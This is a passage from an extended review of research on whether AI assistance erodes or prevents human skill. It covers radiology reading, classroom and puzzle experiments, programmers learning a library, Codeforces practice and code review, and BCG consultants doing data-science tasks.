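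Making people answerable for their decisions does not reliably prevent these errors either. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on some airline pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there, so staff who are asked whether they checked may sincerely give the wrong answer.

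Incentives had a larger effect in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where they roughly doubled how often people rejected wrong answers. Researchers can pay for correct answers because they already know them, but a hospital may not learn for years whether a mammogram was normal. It could therefore reward accurate checking only on cases with known answers.

Planted errors would supply such cases and give reviewers something to find when the tool is very reliable. Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment indirectly supports this, because people monitored better when the system's reliability varied. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes returning control to the operator from time to time as another well-supported way to prevent complacency. Planted errors are unlikely to work without feedback, though. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists saw wrong suggestions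 in 30% of the main set and still followed many of them. In real screening, a clinic would also have to reveal each planted error before it affected a patient, and reviewers would spend paid time on cases that needed no decision.

Some remedies change what the reader sees. Telling Sossavi and colleagues' second readers that a first reading came from an AI raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. Disclosure is easy, but suspicion of the AI can also lead to mistakes, and the same readers dismissed 13 correct AI marks on real cancers. AuntMinnie reports that the eye-tracking researchers want vendors to set the AI to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers may dismiss its false marks. The researchers also want to avoid adding marks, since readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. These aims conflict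 unless the software itself improves, because lowering the score at which it marks a spot adds marks.

Judging a case before seeing the advice is a popular recommendation. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls it the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer, though he cites no trial of it. It might help because people need an opinion of their own to notice when the advice contradicts it. Yao cites a finding that physicians thought more critically when a system contradicted their own assessment and more superficially when it agreed. The habit would do less for a beginner whose own first reading is often wrong. It also takes time. In the Swedish trial, AI support cut the screen-reading workload by 44%, and a full unaided look at each remaining case would use up some of that saving.

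If the software records each reader's first judgement before it displays the advice, the clinic also gets a continuous record of how well its readers do without the AI. The clinic could see whether a reader had missed a cancer from the start or had found it but dismissed it after seeing the AI's advice. Over several years, the same record would show whether her unaided readings were getting worse.

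## Students and puzzle solvers: practice with a chatbot, a test without one

Schools can use the exams they already give to measure what people can do without a tool. In education, researchers can randomly assign hundreds of people to practise with or without AI and then test all of them without it. Most of the people in these experiments were learning the task or had not done it for years, so the results are better evidence of how AI affects learning than of whether it erodes an expert's skill.

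### A thousand students and two AI tools

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 mathematics students at a Turkish high school. About fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions each. In every session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on set problems and then took an exam with their books and laptops closed. The researchers varied only the practice, randomly assigning classes to use textbooks and notes alone, a chatbot based on GPT-4, or a tutor that used the same model but gave hints. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

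The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives these results, converted here to a scale of 100:

| Practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| With the chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| With the tutor | 65 | 32 |

The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, the chatbot students scored 17% lower than the students who had practised without AI. The exam was hard and scores were low, so that is only about 5 points out of 100. In a simpler, preregistered comparison, the loss was 3.5 points. The tutor students scored about the same as the students without AI. The margin of error runs from about 3 points worse to 2 points better, so a loss as large as the chatbot group's is unlikely.

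A school that looked only at the practice scores would have ranked the chatbot above the textbook. The chatbot also narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but the gap returned to its usual size in the exam.

The 17% gap may simply reflect what the students without AI learned by solving problems themselves during the practice period. The experiment had no group that skipped practice, so it cannot show whether the chatbot harmed students' existing mathematics skills or just failed to improve them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes a protocol for tests of this kind that includes a group that spends the same amount of time on something unrelated. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, also warns against applying the 17% figure to education in general, because it comes from particular problems and one generation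 of AI.

### Answers and hints

Students saw the same chat window with both tools, but the hidden instructions differed. The chatbot's instructions contained the problem and required it to help the student and follow the student's requests. The tutor's instructions also contained the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, which teachers had written. These instructions barred the tutor from ever giving the full solution. Before helping, it had to ask what the student had tried and where they were stuck. It then gave the smallest hint possible, and a larger one only if the student still struggled.

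One problem asked for the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student asked for the answer, the chatbot would typically solve the problem and give the equation, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. The tutor would ask what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and it had a prepared correction for students who thought the slope was 2 instead of 2/3.

Between half and two-thirds of the chatbot students' opening messages asked for the answer or just repeated the question. By the fourth session, the tutor students most often opened with their own answer for the tutor to check.

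The chatbot was also right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. Its mistakes do not seem to explain the students' poor exam results. When it tended to reason wrongly about a practice problem, students did worse on that problem but not clearly worse on the matching exam problem. They seem to have copied its answers without following them, because its arithmetic errors lowered their practice scores about as much as its errors in method. Students who read the solutions should have caught the arithmetic errors more often. Copying the wrong answers was a commission error, and the students made it in work that counted towards their grades.

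The tutor gave hints instead of answers, but it also had the correct answers, so comparing it with the chatbot does not isolate the effect of hints. The analysis of errors suggests that withholding answers mattered more than having the correct ones. *AIfred* (2026), an evaluation of a desk robot designed for learning, is consistent with this. People scored 6.7 out of 10 on a mathematics assignment with the robot and 7.3 with ChatGPT, not a significant difference. On a second problem, without help, the robot's users scored 7.0 and ChatGPT's users 4.4.

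Even so, the Turkish tutor students learned no more than students with a textbook, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice. One reason may be that the tutor showed them whether an answer was right. A student could keep guessing until she got the right answer, which would raise her practice score without teaching her the method.

### What the students thought they had learned

After each exam, the students answered a short survey. The chatbot students rated their learning and exam performance no lower than the students without AI did. The tutor students rated their exam performance higher than the students without AI did, although their scores were no better. Compared with the students without AI, the chatbot students were willing to give up about two more minutes of exam time for AI help, and the tutor students nearly four more.

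Like the learners in Soderstrom and Bjork's review, these students misjudged their own learning, so a school can't count on students to notice when they aren't learning anything from a tool.

### Giving up sooner

A newer chatbot would make far fewer mistakes in school algebra but would not necessarily teach students more. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people an assistant with the correct solution to every fraction problem, and still found a loss in performance once they took it away.

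Researchers ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States, recruited online. In two of the experiments, people worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used five reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test, followed by three more without AI. Each experiment took about 15 minutes. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

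| Final three problems, without AI | Solved after using AI | Solved by controls | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeat | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the repeat.

The large gap in the first experiment is partly due to a flawed exclusion rule. To screen out people who could not do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. After this exclusion and an attention check, the control group had lost 26% of its members and the AI group only 3%. The AI group had kept weak solvers of the kind that the control group had lost, so it would probably have scored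 lower even if using the AI had no effect.

In the repeat, everyone first did three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers excluded those who got all three wrong. The two groups then lost similar shares of participants, about 12% and 13%. The control group also got a sidebar with worked solutions to the easy problems, which disappeared when the AI did. Both groups therefore saw a sudden change on the screen, which might have put the AI users off the first time. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the smaller figure is the better estimate for fractions.

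Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence that does not depend on ability, because there was no penalty for a wrong answer. But people also skip problems when they don't know how to do them. The control group had just worked through similar fraction problems and had the method fresh in their minds. Someone who had copied the answers would find the next problem harder and have more reason to skip it, even if she was just as willing to persist.

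The reading experiment is better evidence of reduced effort, since five questions can't teach an adult much about reading, although the control group had still practised the question format more. Skipping does not explain the whole loss, because in the repeat with fractions, AI users solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83% for the control group.

Liu and colleagues suggest two ways AI might reduce persistence. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect tasks to take seconds, so working alone feels like more effort. They may also never find out how much they could have done by themselves. The experiments did not test either idea. Giving up was also easy because participants earned the same for right and wrong answers. That can't fully explain lower scores after AI use, because the chatbot also lowered the Turkish students' scores on an exam that counted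 towards their grades.

At the end of the repeat, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers, 27% said they had used it for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. The answer-seekers solved 65% of the final problems, the hint-seekers 76% and the non-users 89%. People chose how to use the assistant, so these differences don't show that getting answers is more harmful than getting hints. The non-users beat the control group by 12 points, and an assistant they didn't use cannot have made them better at fractions. They were probably more able or more determined from the start, although the three easy problems had shown no significant difference between the groups. The answer-seekers may have been less able or less determined.

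### Putting a price on help

Researchers can't easily control whether people want hints or answers, but they can make help more or less attractive. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) did this with logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. Their 124 participants, all graduates, had to put six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could ask for help, then alone again. Each request revealed one object's correct position. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was never wrong.

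A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents. The researchers randomly assigned people to pay 0.1 points per request for help, to pay 0.18, or to have no help available. They measured performance by dividing the average number of objects placed correctly by the average number of minutes spent on a puzzle.

| Help in the middle phase | Requests per person | Gain in correct objects a minute, first phase to last | Seconds per puzzle in the last phase |
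|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.95 | 92 |
| 0.18 points a request | 3.33 | 1.66 | 87 |
| 0.1 points a request | 6.67 | 1.32 | 112 |

People asked for help twice as often at the lower price, but individuals varied so much that the difference was only weakly significant. All three groups improved with practice. The group with cheap help seems to have improved least, although its difference from the group without help was also only weakly significant. By the end, the cheap-help group was as accurate as the others but took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the group without help. Because the researchers set the price at random, this is some evidence that easily available help slowed learning. People who paid the higher price ended up about as fast as those without help, so even a small cost may have kept them working on the puzzles themselves.

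Wu and colleagues also checked how well people's scores in the middle phase predicted what they could do alone later, by fitting a single line to everyone's scores. The line overestimated the later scores of people who had asked for help by 0.22 correct objects a minute, or about 6%, and underestimated everyone else's by 0.15. So among people with the same score in the middle phase, those who had used help would later score roughly 0.37 lower on average than those who had not. A teacher or employer who judged people by their assisted work would also overestimate what they could do alone, although the error in this experiment was modest.

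To see which habits went with learning, the researchers combined accuracy and speed into one estimate of each person's skill. In standardised units, the expected gain was:

gain = 0.67 − 0.53 × starting skill + 0.13 × share of time spent working alone

People who started out weaker gained more, and so did people who worked longer before they asked for help. For an average person, one more minute of working alone, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. The number of requests made no difference once starting skill was accounted for. This suggests that trying first matters more than how often someone asks. But people chose how long to try, so this is a correlation, and the estimate for time alone was barely distinguishable from zero.

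### Tests a week and six weeks later

In these experiments, participants took the unaided test within minutes of practicing or after a short break. Testing that soon can mislead, as it did in the joystick experiment, and a few researchers have waited longer before testing.

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned 120 business students in Brazil to prepare a ten-minute presentation about AI with or without ChatGPT, and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT users got 57.5% of the questions right and the others got 68.5%. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, though in nearly equal numbers from each group. Barcaui did not check whether the control group had really avoided AI.

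Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT users forgot faster, but he did not test what the students knew just after they studied. His forgetting curves start both groups at 100%. The ChatGPT users may have forgotten more or learned less to begin with.

They had also studied for an average of 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the others. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap fell from 11 percentage points to 6.5. Part of the loss may therefore have come from studying less, and some students might accept that loss to save 2.6 hours.

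Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped students learn. They gave 210 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Some were allowed to use ChatGPT, and about 69% of these did. In a test without AI immediately afterwards, the group with access scored 6.3 percentage points higher than the control group, which scored 56.3%. A week later, they were still 3.7 points ahead, an advantage of about 0.20 SD (0.27 SD in the paper's introduction) that was only weakly significant.

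Students who had been allowed ChatGPT were more likely to break the rules during the tests, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating, rather than learning, accounts for 40% of their immediate advantage. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* notes that a one-week test cannot establish effects that last for months.

Time on task may help explain why the two experiments had different results. Barcaui's students could finish early, and those with ChatGPT did. The Middlebury students had to stay for most of the hour, and those with ChatGPT spent about as long on the task as the others, with a little less time drafting and perhaps more reading and searching. But the Turkish students also practised in timed lessons, and the chatbot still lowered their exam scores. The type of task probably matters too. A student can finish a mathematics problem by copying the answer, whereas the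 Middlebury students knew they had to learn about a topic and most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts. Those who mainly had it write for them produced better essays that day, but that advantage was gone a week later.

Contractor and Reyes also compared their result with those of other randomised studies that had unaided tests and a group without AI. The effects ranged from a loss of 0.19 SD, in the Turkish experiment, to a gain of 0.42 SD. The Middlebury students who had not been allowed AI guessed that it would have given them 2.5 more correct answers out of ten on the later test, but the actual difference was about 0.4.

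Outside experiments, students can stop working once the chatbot has answered. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) looks at how mathematics practice changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. When unsupervised, students began to finish word problems faster and get more of them right. In supervised tests, their speed did not change, and their scores on word problems fell. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, many US colleges let new students practise in an online program called ALEKS and then retake the test that decides which course they can join. Before ChatGPT, that practice generally helped.

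The researchers did not observe which students used AI, and students tested after 2022 differed from earlier ones in other ways, such as how much the pandemic had disrupted their schooling. That disruption could explain lower scores on supervised tests, but it is hard to see how it could also explain faster and better unsupervised work.

### Unfamiliar problems and established skill

None of these experiments shows atrophy. Fifteen minutes with an assistant can't have made adults forget the fractions they learned at school. The control group got a refresher that people who copied the answers mostly missed. The Turkish and Brazilian students were still learning, so their lower scores are evidence of never-skilling, at least during the study.

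The experiments also provide little evidence about error detection. Wu and colleagues' assistant was always right, and Liu and colleagues' assistant had the correct solution to every fraction problem, so their users had few if any errors to catch. The Turkish students encountered plenty of errors and seem to have copied many of them, but their exam did not test whether they could find mistakes in someone else's work.

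Most of the tests used problems much like the ones people had practised on:

| Study | Time between practice and test | What the test contained |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Same lesson | Problems that closely matched the practice problems |
| Liu and colleagues | None | Similar problems, including one fraction problem repeated exactly |
| Wu and colleagues | A short break | New puzzles of the same kind |
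| Contractor and Reyes | None, then a week | New questions on the same topic, then a new essay as well |
| Barcaui | 45 days | Questions that included applying ideas to new situations |

Barcaui's test comes closest to measuring transfer, but he did not report separate scores for new situations. The chatbot students' worse results on the Turkish exam are more striking because its problems closely resembled the ones they had just handed in. On unfamiliar problems, students who had learned to work alone might have had a bigger advantage, or everyone might have struggled equally.

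*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms, tested transfer more directly. It compared how students who had made a mistake did on the next topic after receiving a written hint, help from a human tutor, or help from LearnLM, an AI tutor that people supervised. The success rate was 53.3% after a written hint and 61.7% after a human tutor, although the adjusted difference of 4.6 points could be due to chance. Students tutored by LearnLM almost certainly did better than those given written hints, which suggests that a tutoring conversation with AI can help students with material it did not cover.

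But all of these students got some kind of help. *StudentBench* (2026), a large study of preparation for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, found equal immediate gains from AI and human tutors, but it also had no group that practised alone. Neither study can show whether students would have learned as much by working through the problems themselves.

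## Programmers: working code, weaker debugging, and contests where AI is banned

None of the school experiments tested whether students could find mistakes in someone else's work, which programmers do routinely. Code can look right and still fail, and debugging means finding out why. People need the same skill to check code written by AI, so a debugging test taken without AI shows fairly directly how well they could supervise it.

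### Fifty-two developers and an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks using Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. The researchers randomly gave half of them an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. They asked everyone to work as fast as possible. Afterwards, all 52 took a 14-question quiz without AI.

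The developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that could easily be due to chance. Everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without it ran out of time.

The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on questions about what a piece of code did. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, and with 14 questions divided among three types, one or two unusual questions could affect it.

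Answering a debugging question is much like reviewing an AI's code, because both require a developer to find and explain a fault in a program. But developers answering a debugging question know that something may be wrong, while reviewers at work have to suspect it unprompted. The low quiz scores therefore suggest that developers lacked the skill to recognise errors, rather than that they failed to look for them. The quiz did not test whether they would look without being prompted.

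This was never-skilling, since nobody in the trial had any skill with Trio to lose. The paper refers to an "erosion" of skills, and Scientific American introduced its report on the trial by saying that reliance on AI "degrades the abilities" of software engineers. Both descriptions suggest atrophy, which the trial did not test. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. The developers without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so even practised programmers seem to have learned less about an unfamiliar tool with AI help.

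The developers took the quiz right after the tasks, so it did not measure how much they would remember later. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar pattern among students, who did better on a programming task with ChatGPT but retained less.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping the control group from using AI. In their first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the second, despite stricter instructions. For the main trial, the researchers switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Online experiments that don't check whether the control group used AI may therefore underestimate its effect.

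### Fewer errors to learn from

The median developer with AI ran into one error while working, compared with three for the median developer without it. Shen and Tamkin think this explains much of the difference in learning.

Some errors, such as a misspelt name, teach very little. Others come from misunderstanding Trio. In Trio code, calling certain functions only prepares them to run, and the programmer has to add "await" to run them. If she forgets, Python warns that the function was never awaited. To fix this, she has to learn the difference between preparing a function and running it, which the quiz covered. The assistant's code usually worked the first time, so developers who used it saw far fewer of these warnings.

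This explanation fits the Bjorks' theory that people learn more when they have to struggle for an answer. It would also explain why the gap was widest in debugging, which the control group had just been practising. But the trial did not vary the number of errors separately from the use of AI. The AI group also spent less time actively coding, which could have reduced their learning in other ways. To test the explanation, researchers could give programmers the same AI-written code with planted faults, then have half fix the faults alone and half ask an assistant to fix them.

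Extra work did not help by itself. Developers who retyped the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but scored about the same on the quiz.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
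| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions at first, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 69%, close to the 67% average of the developers without AI. The 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. The researchers counted a pattern as high-scoring because the people in it scored well, so the first 12 are roughly the better half of the AI group. A fair comparison would be with the better half of the control group, which presumably scored well above 67%. The similar averages therefore don't show that AI does no harm to people who ask for explanations.

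The developers also chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understood similar libraries could ask a good conceptual question and write the code herself, while someone who was lost might have had little choice but to ask for the answer. The four people who kept asking the assistant to fix their code were the slowest and scored the lowest. They may have learned little because the assistant solved their problems, or needed so much help because they were already struggling. The highest average score comes from only two people. Anthropic says these patterns do not establish what caused the differences in learning.

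A better test would randomly assign developers either an assistant that only explains or one that only writes code, much as the Turkish school experiment compared hints with answers.

Unlike the Turkish students, the AI users seemed to realise that they had learned less. They rated their learning lower than the control group did, and some wrote that they had felt "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked. However, they answered these questions after the quiz, which may have shown them what they had missed.

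Shen and Tamkin expected people to learn even less from coding agents, which can write and change whole files with little human involvement. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested something close to this by having 54 students build a website with either an agent or a chatbot. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), the students who used the agent did substantially worse on questions about what they had built and what its parts were for.

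### Years of practice on Codeforces

An hour with a new library is too short to show much about how AI affects a programmer over several years. Yao studied these longer-term effects using records from 2018 to 2025 for 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise programming problems and compete in contests. Each user gets a rating from the contests, which, as in chess, measures skill relative to other users.

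Codeforces does not record who uses AI, so Yao looked for signs that AI use would be likely to leave in people's practice. A programmer working without AI often submits a solution that fails, finds the fault and tries again. One who submits an AI's solution will more often succeed the first time, but if it fails, she may be unable to fix it quickly because she did not write it. Yao combined three signs into one score: a higher share of problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer retries within half an hour of a failure.

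Yao found that before AI tools were available, higher-rated users had, if anything, slightly lower scores on these measures. This is evidence against the idea that high scores simply reflect better programmers needing fewer attempts. Other checks suggest that the score may partly reflect changes in how people practise that have nothing to do with AI. The AI-like pattern was more common among newer users, but it did not jump when ChatGPT came out, and established users did not change their habits then. Newer and established users also differed most on fairly hard problems and hardly at all on the easiest ones, where an AI was most likely to get the answer right immediately.

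Yao then compared these scores with rating growth among 6,690 users who remained active after ChatGPT's release. Of these, 5,283 had no known link to two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school students. In this group, each additional standard deviation of AI-like practice was associated with about 18 points less rating growth, or about 6% of the average gain of 300 points. For the 1,407 users on the rosters of the elite contests, the shortfall was about 4 points and could have been due to chance.

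The shortfall in the open pool was nearly twice as steep among people who had joined after June 2021, when GitHub released Copilot, an early AI coding tool. Among those who had joined before 2019, it was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits the idea that AI mainly affects people who are still building their skills. But ratings may partly reflect AI use during contests, which are online and unsupervised. Codeforces had no rule against AI in them until September 2024, and it still cannot check whether people comply.

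### What the AI-free finals can measure

ICPC and IOI finals take place in person, under supervision and without AI. Among contestants at the 2023 to 2025 ICPC finals who had joined Codeforces after Copilot's release, Yao found that those whose practice had shifted more towards the AI-like pattern tended to be on teams that solved more problems. This association narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055), but it differed significantly from the one among contestants who had joined before 2019 (p = 0.028). Based on that difference, a shift one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8.

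The result is based on 67 newer contestants, and teammates share a score, so the scores don't show who solved what. A more cautious statistical method raises the second p-value to 0.18. At the IOI, the association was in the same direction but too uncertain to provide much evidence.

Yao attributes the contrast with the open pool to the contests selecting people by how they use AI. Suppose two students both start solving more practice problems on the first attempt. One copies the AI's solutions, while the other works out her own approach and asks the AI to criticise it before she submits. Their practice records could look the same, but the first student learns little and will probably fail the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI. The second is more likely to reach the finals. Among finalists, AI-like practice would then mostly reflect the second student's way of using AI.

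The positive result therefore does not show that practising with AI makes the average programmer better, because anyone it held back would probably not have reached the finals. It also does not show that the qualifying rounds improve how people practise. The rounds may lead people to prepare by working harder on their own, or they may only select people who would have worked that way anyway.

There are other possible explanations. Elite contestants often have coaches, teammates and carefully chosen problems, which might protect them from the effects of poor practice. The analysis also excluded a larger share of them than of other users (43% against 34%) for no longer practising enough on Codeforces. When Yao relaxed this activity requirement, the elite users showed a significant shortfall too.

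The two findings also conflict less directly than they seem to. Yao compared people in the open pool by how AI-like their practice was, whereas the ICPC comparison was based on how much each person's practice had changed. That kind of change had no clear association with rating growth in the open pool.

AI-free contests are still a much better guide to unaided skill than practice records. They also test some transfer, since contestants face new problems. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose 2026 report Yao cites, similarly suggests letting students use AI freely on assignments if the main assessment bans it. But contests provide no evidence about people who never qualify for them, and contestants solve short problems rather than find faults in a large body of someone else's code.

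### How professionals review AI-written code

Software companies usually have a colleague review each proposed change, called a pull request, before adding it to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. The company roughly reached that goal ten months later, and by then it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

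Pull requests had tripled, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

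This could be good news if the AI's code had few serious faults or the automated reviewers caught them. But these measures miss many defects and problems that make code hard to maintain, as He and colleagues point out. As in the earlier example of the weaker reviewer, steady results cannot show how many errors the people would have caught.

The company's reviewers do not seem to have become careless about AI's code in particular. Pull requests with the AI label received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones without it and took about 20% longer to get through review. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers therefore got about as much practice at commenting on code as before, while a growing share of the company's code received no reviewer comments.

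*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. People who took part often instructed an agent instead of judging the code independently.

Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, but they described much the same checks for both. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, found something similar when they tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reviewing four files of human-written code, with some passages falsely labelled as AI-generated. Reviewers spent longer looking at the labelled passages, up to 60% longer when the code was complex, but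 the length of their eye jumps, which tend to be shorter when someone reads closely, hardly changed.

The researchers planted faults in all four files but did not score whether the reviewers found them, so the experiment measured attention but not error detection. Reviewers who look more may not find more faults, just as the mammogram readers could look at a cancer and still dismiss it.

In Latif, Raihan and colleagues' *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 99.1% of 116 professional developers in Bangladesh said they had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Most developers could probably say the same about a colleague's code, and the survey had no such comparison. More unusually, 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards. Developers who said they read the code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs. Whether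 developers understood the code depended less on seniority than on having written it themselves or sharing a team's conventions.

### Experienced developers without AI

Nobody appears to have measured whether experienced developers have become worse at programming without AI since they started using it. The studies of professional review record what people do when AI is available, and Shen and Tamkin tested how well people learned something new. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on AI and learning more generally. The datasets covering millions of AI interactions don't measure learning, and most studies that do measure it have at most about a thousand participants.

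*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa et al., 2025) found that after Copilot's introduction, the core developers of open-source projects produced 19% less original code and reviewed 6.5% more of other people's code. Their skill at writing code may have declined because they practiced it less, but they got slightly more practice at checking code, so their error detection might have held up or improved.

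Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge. They surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI let them do, but did not test their skill. In 36.9% of the responses, developers described work that had previously been impractical or beyond their reach. Where they had lacked the knowledge to do that work, any failure to judge the AI's output would be never-skilling.

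Among long-standing Codeforces users, AI-like practice had no clear link to slower rating growth, which is slightly reassuring. However, ratings only compare users with one another, so they would stay the same if everyone's skill declined equally.

A before-and-after test of their debugging would need a comparison group of developers who kept working without AI, and such developers are becoming hard to find. At the company He and colleagues studied, only 36 developers were still working without AI after February 2026.

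## Consultants and patent lawyers: better work with the tool, then a test without it

Two teams of researchers have run experiments in which professionals worked with an AI tool and were then tested without it. In one, business consultants spent a few hours on data science, which was new to most of them. In the other, patent lawyers spent three months on the kind of work they did for a living. The trials bear on whether people must already be good at a job before an AI tool can make them better at it.

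### Consultants try data science

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran the trial in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), the firm whose consultants GPT-4 had misled on a strategy case in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Most of the 986 participants had no coding experience. The researchers randomly gave some of them ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training on it. The control group got 20 minutes of training on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public sources.

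Each consultant then had to do two of three 90-minute tasks: writing Python code to clean and merge two data sets, building and assessing a predictive model, and checking and correcting a statistical analysis by ChatGPT. BCG's data scientists and researchers at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could help with them but not complete them alone.

The scores come from the 487 consultants who submitted work, about half of those who took part. The paper's abstract gives a sample of 573. Data scientists at BCG did the same tasks without AI to set a benchmark. The table combines the paper's figures with approximate ones from a BCG brief on the trial. The last column is the sum of the other two.

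| Task | AI group's lead over controls | AI group's gap to data scientists | Controls' gap to data scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 49 points | about 15 points | about 64 points |
| Checking ChatGPT's statistics | 20 points | about 12 points | about 32 points |
| Prediction | 17 points | about 25 points | about 42 points |

Consultants who already knew some coding and had ChatGPT did as well as the data scientists on the coding and statistics tasks. The comparison favors the consultants, because the data scientists worked without ChatGPT and a firm would presumably let them use it too.

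Everyone then answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT. The researchers found no evidence that its earlier users did better than the controls, even though they had just produced far better work with it. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which helps its wearer lift heavy loads only while it is worn.

Both groups may still have learned something, since the controls had also spent up to three hours on the tasks. The result does not show atrophy, because most of the consultants had no data science skill to lose. Even "never-skilling" is a strong term when they had only an afternoon to learn. But a manager who saw only the code could easily have concluded that the AI group had learned to write it.

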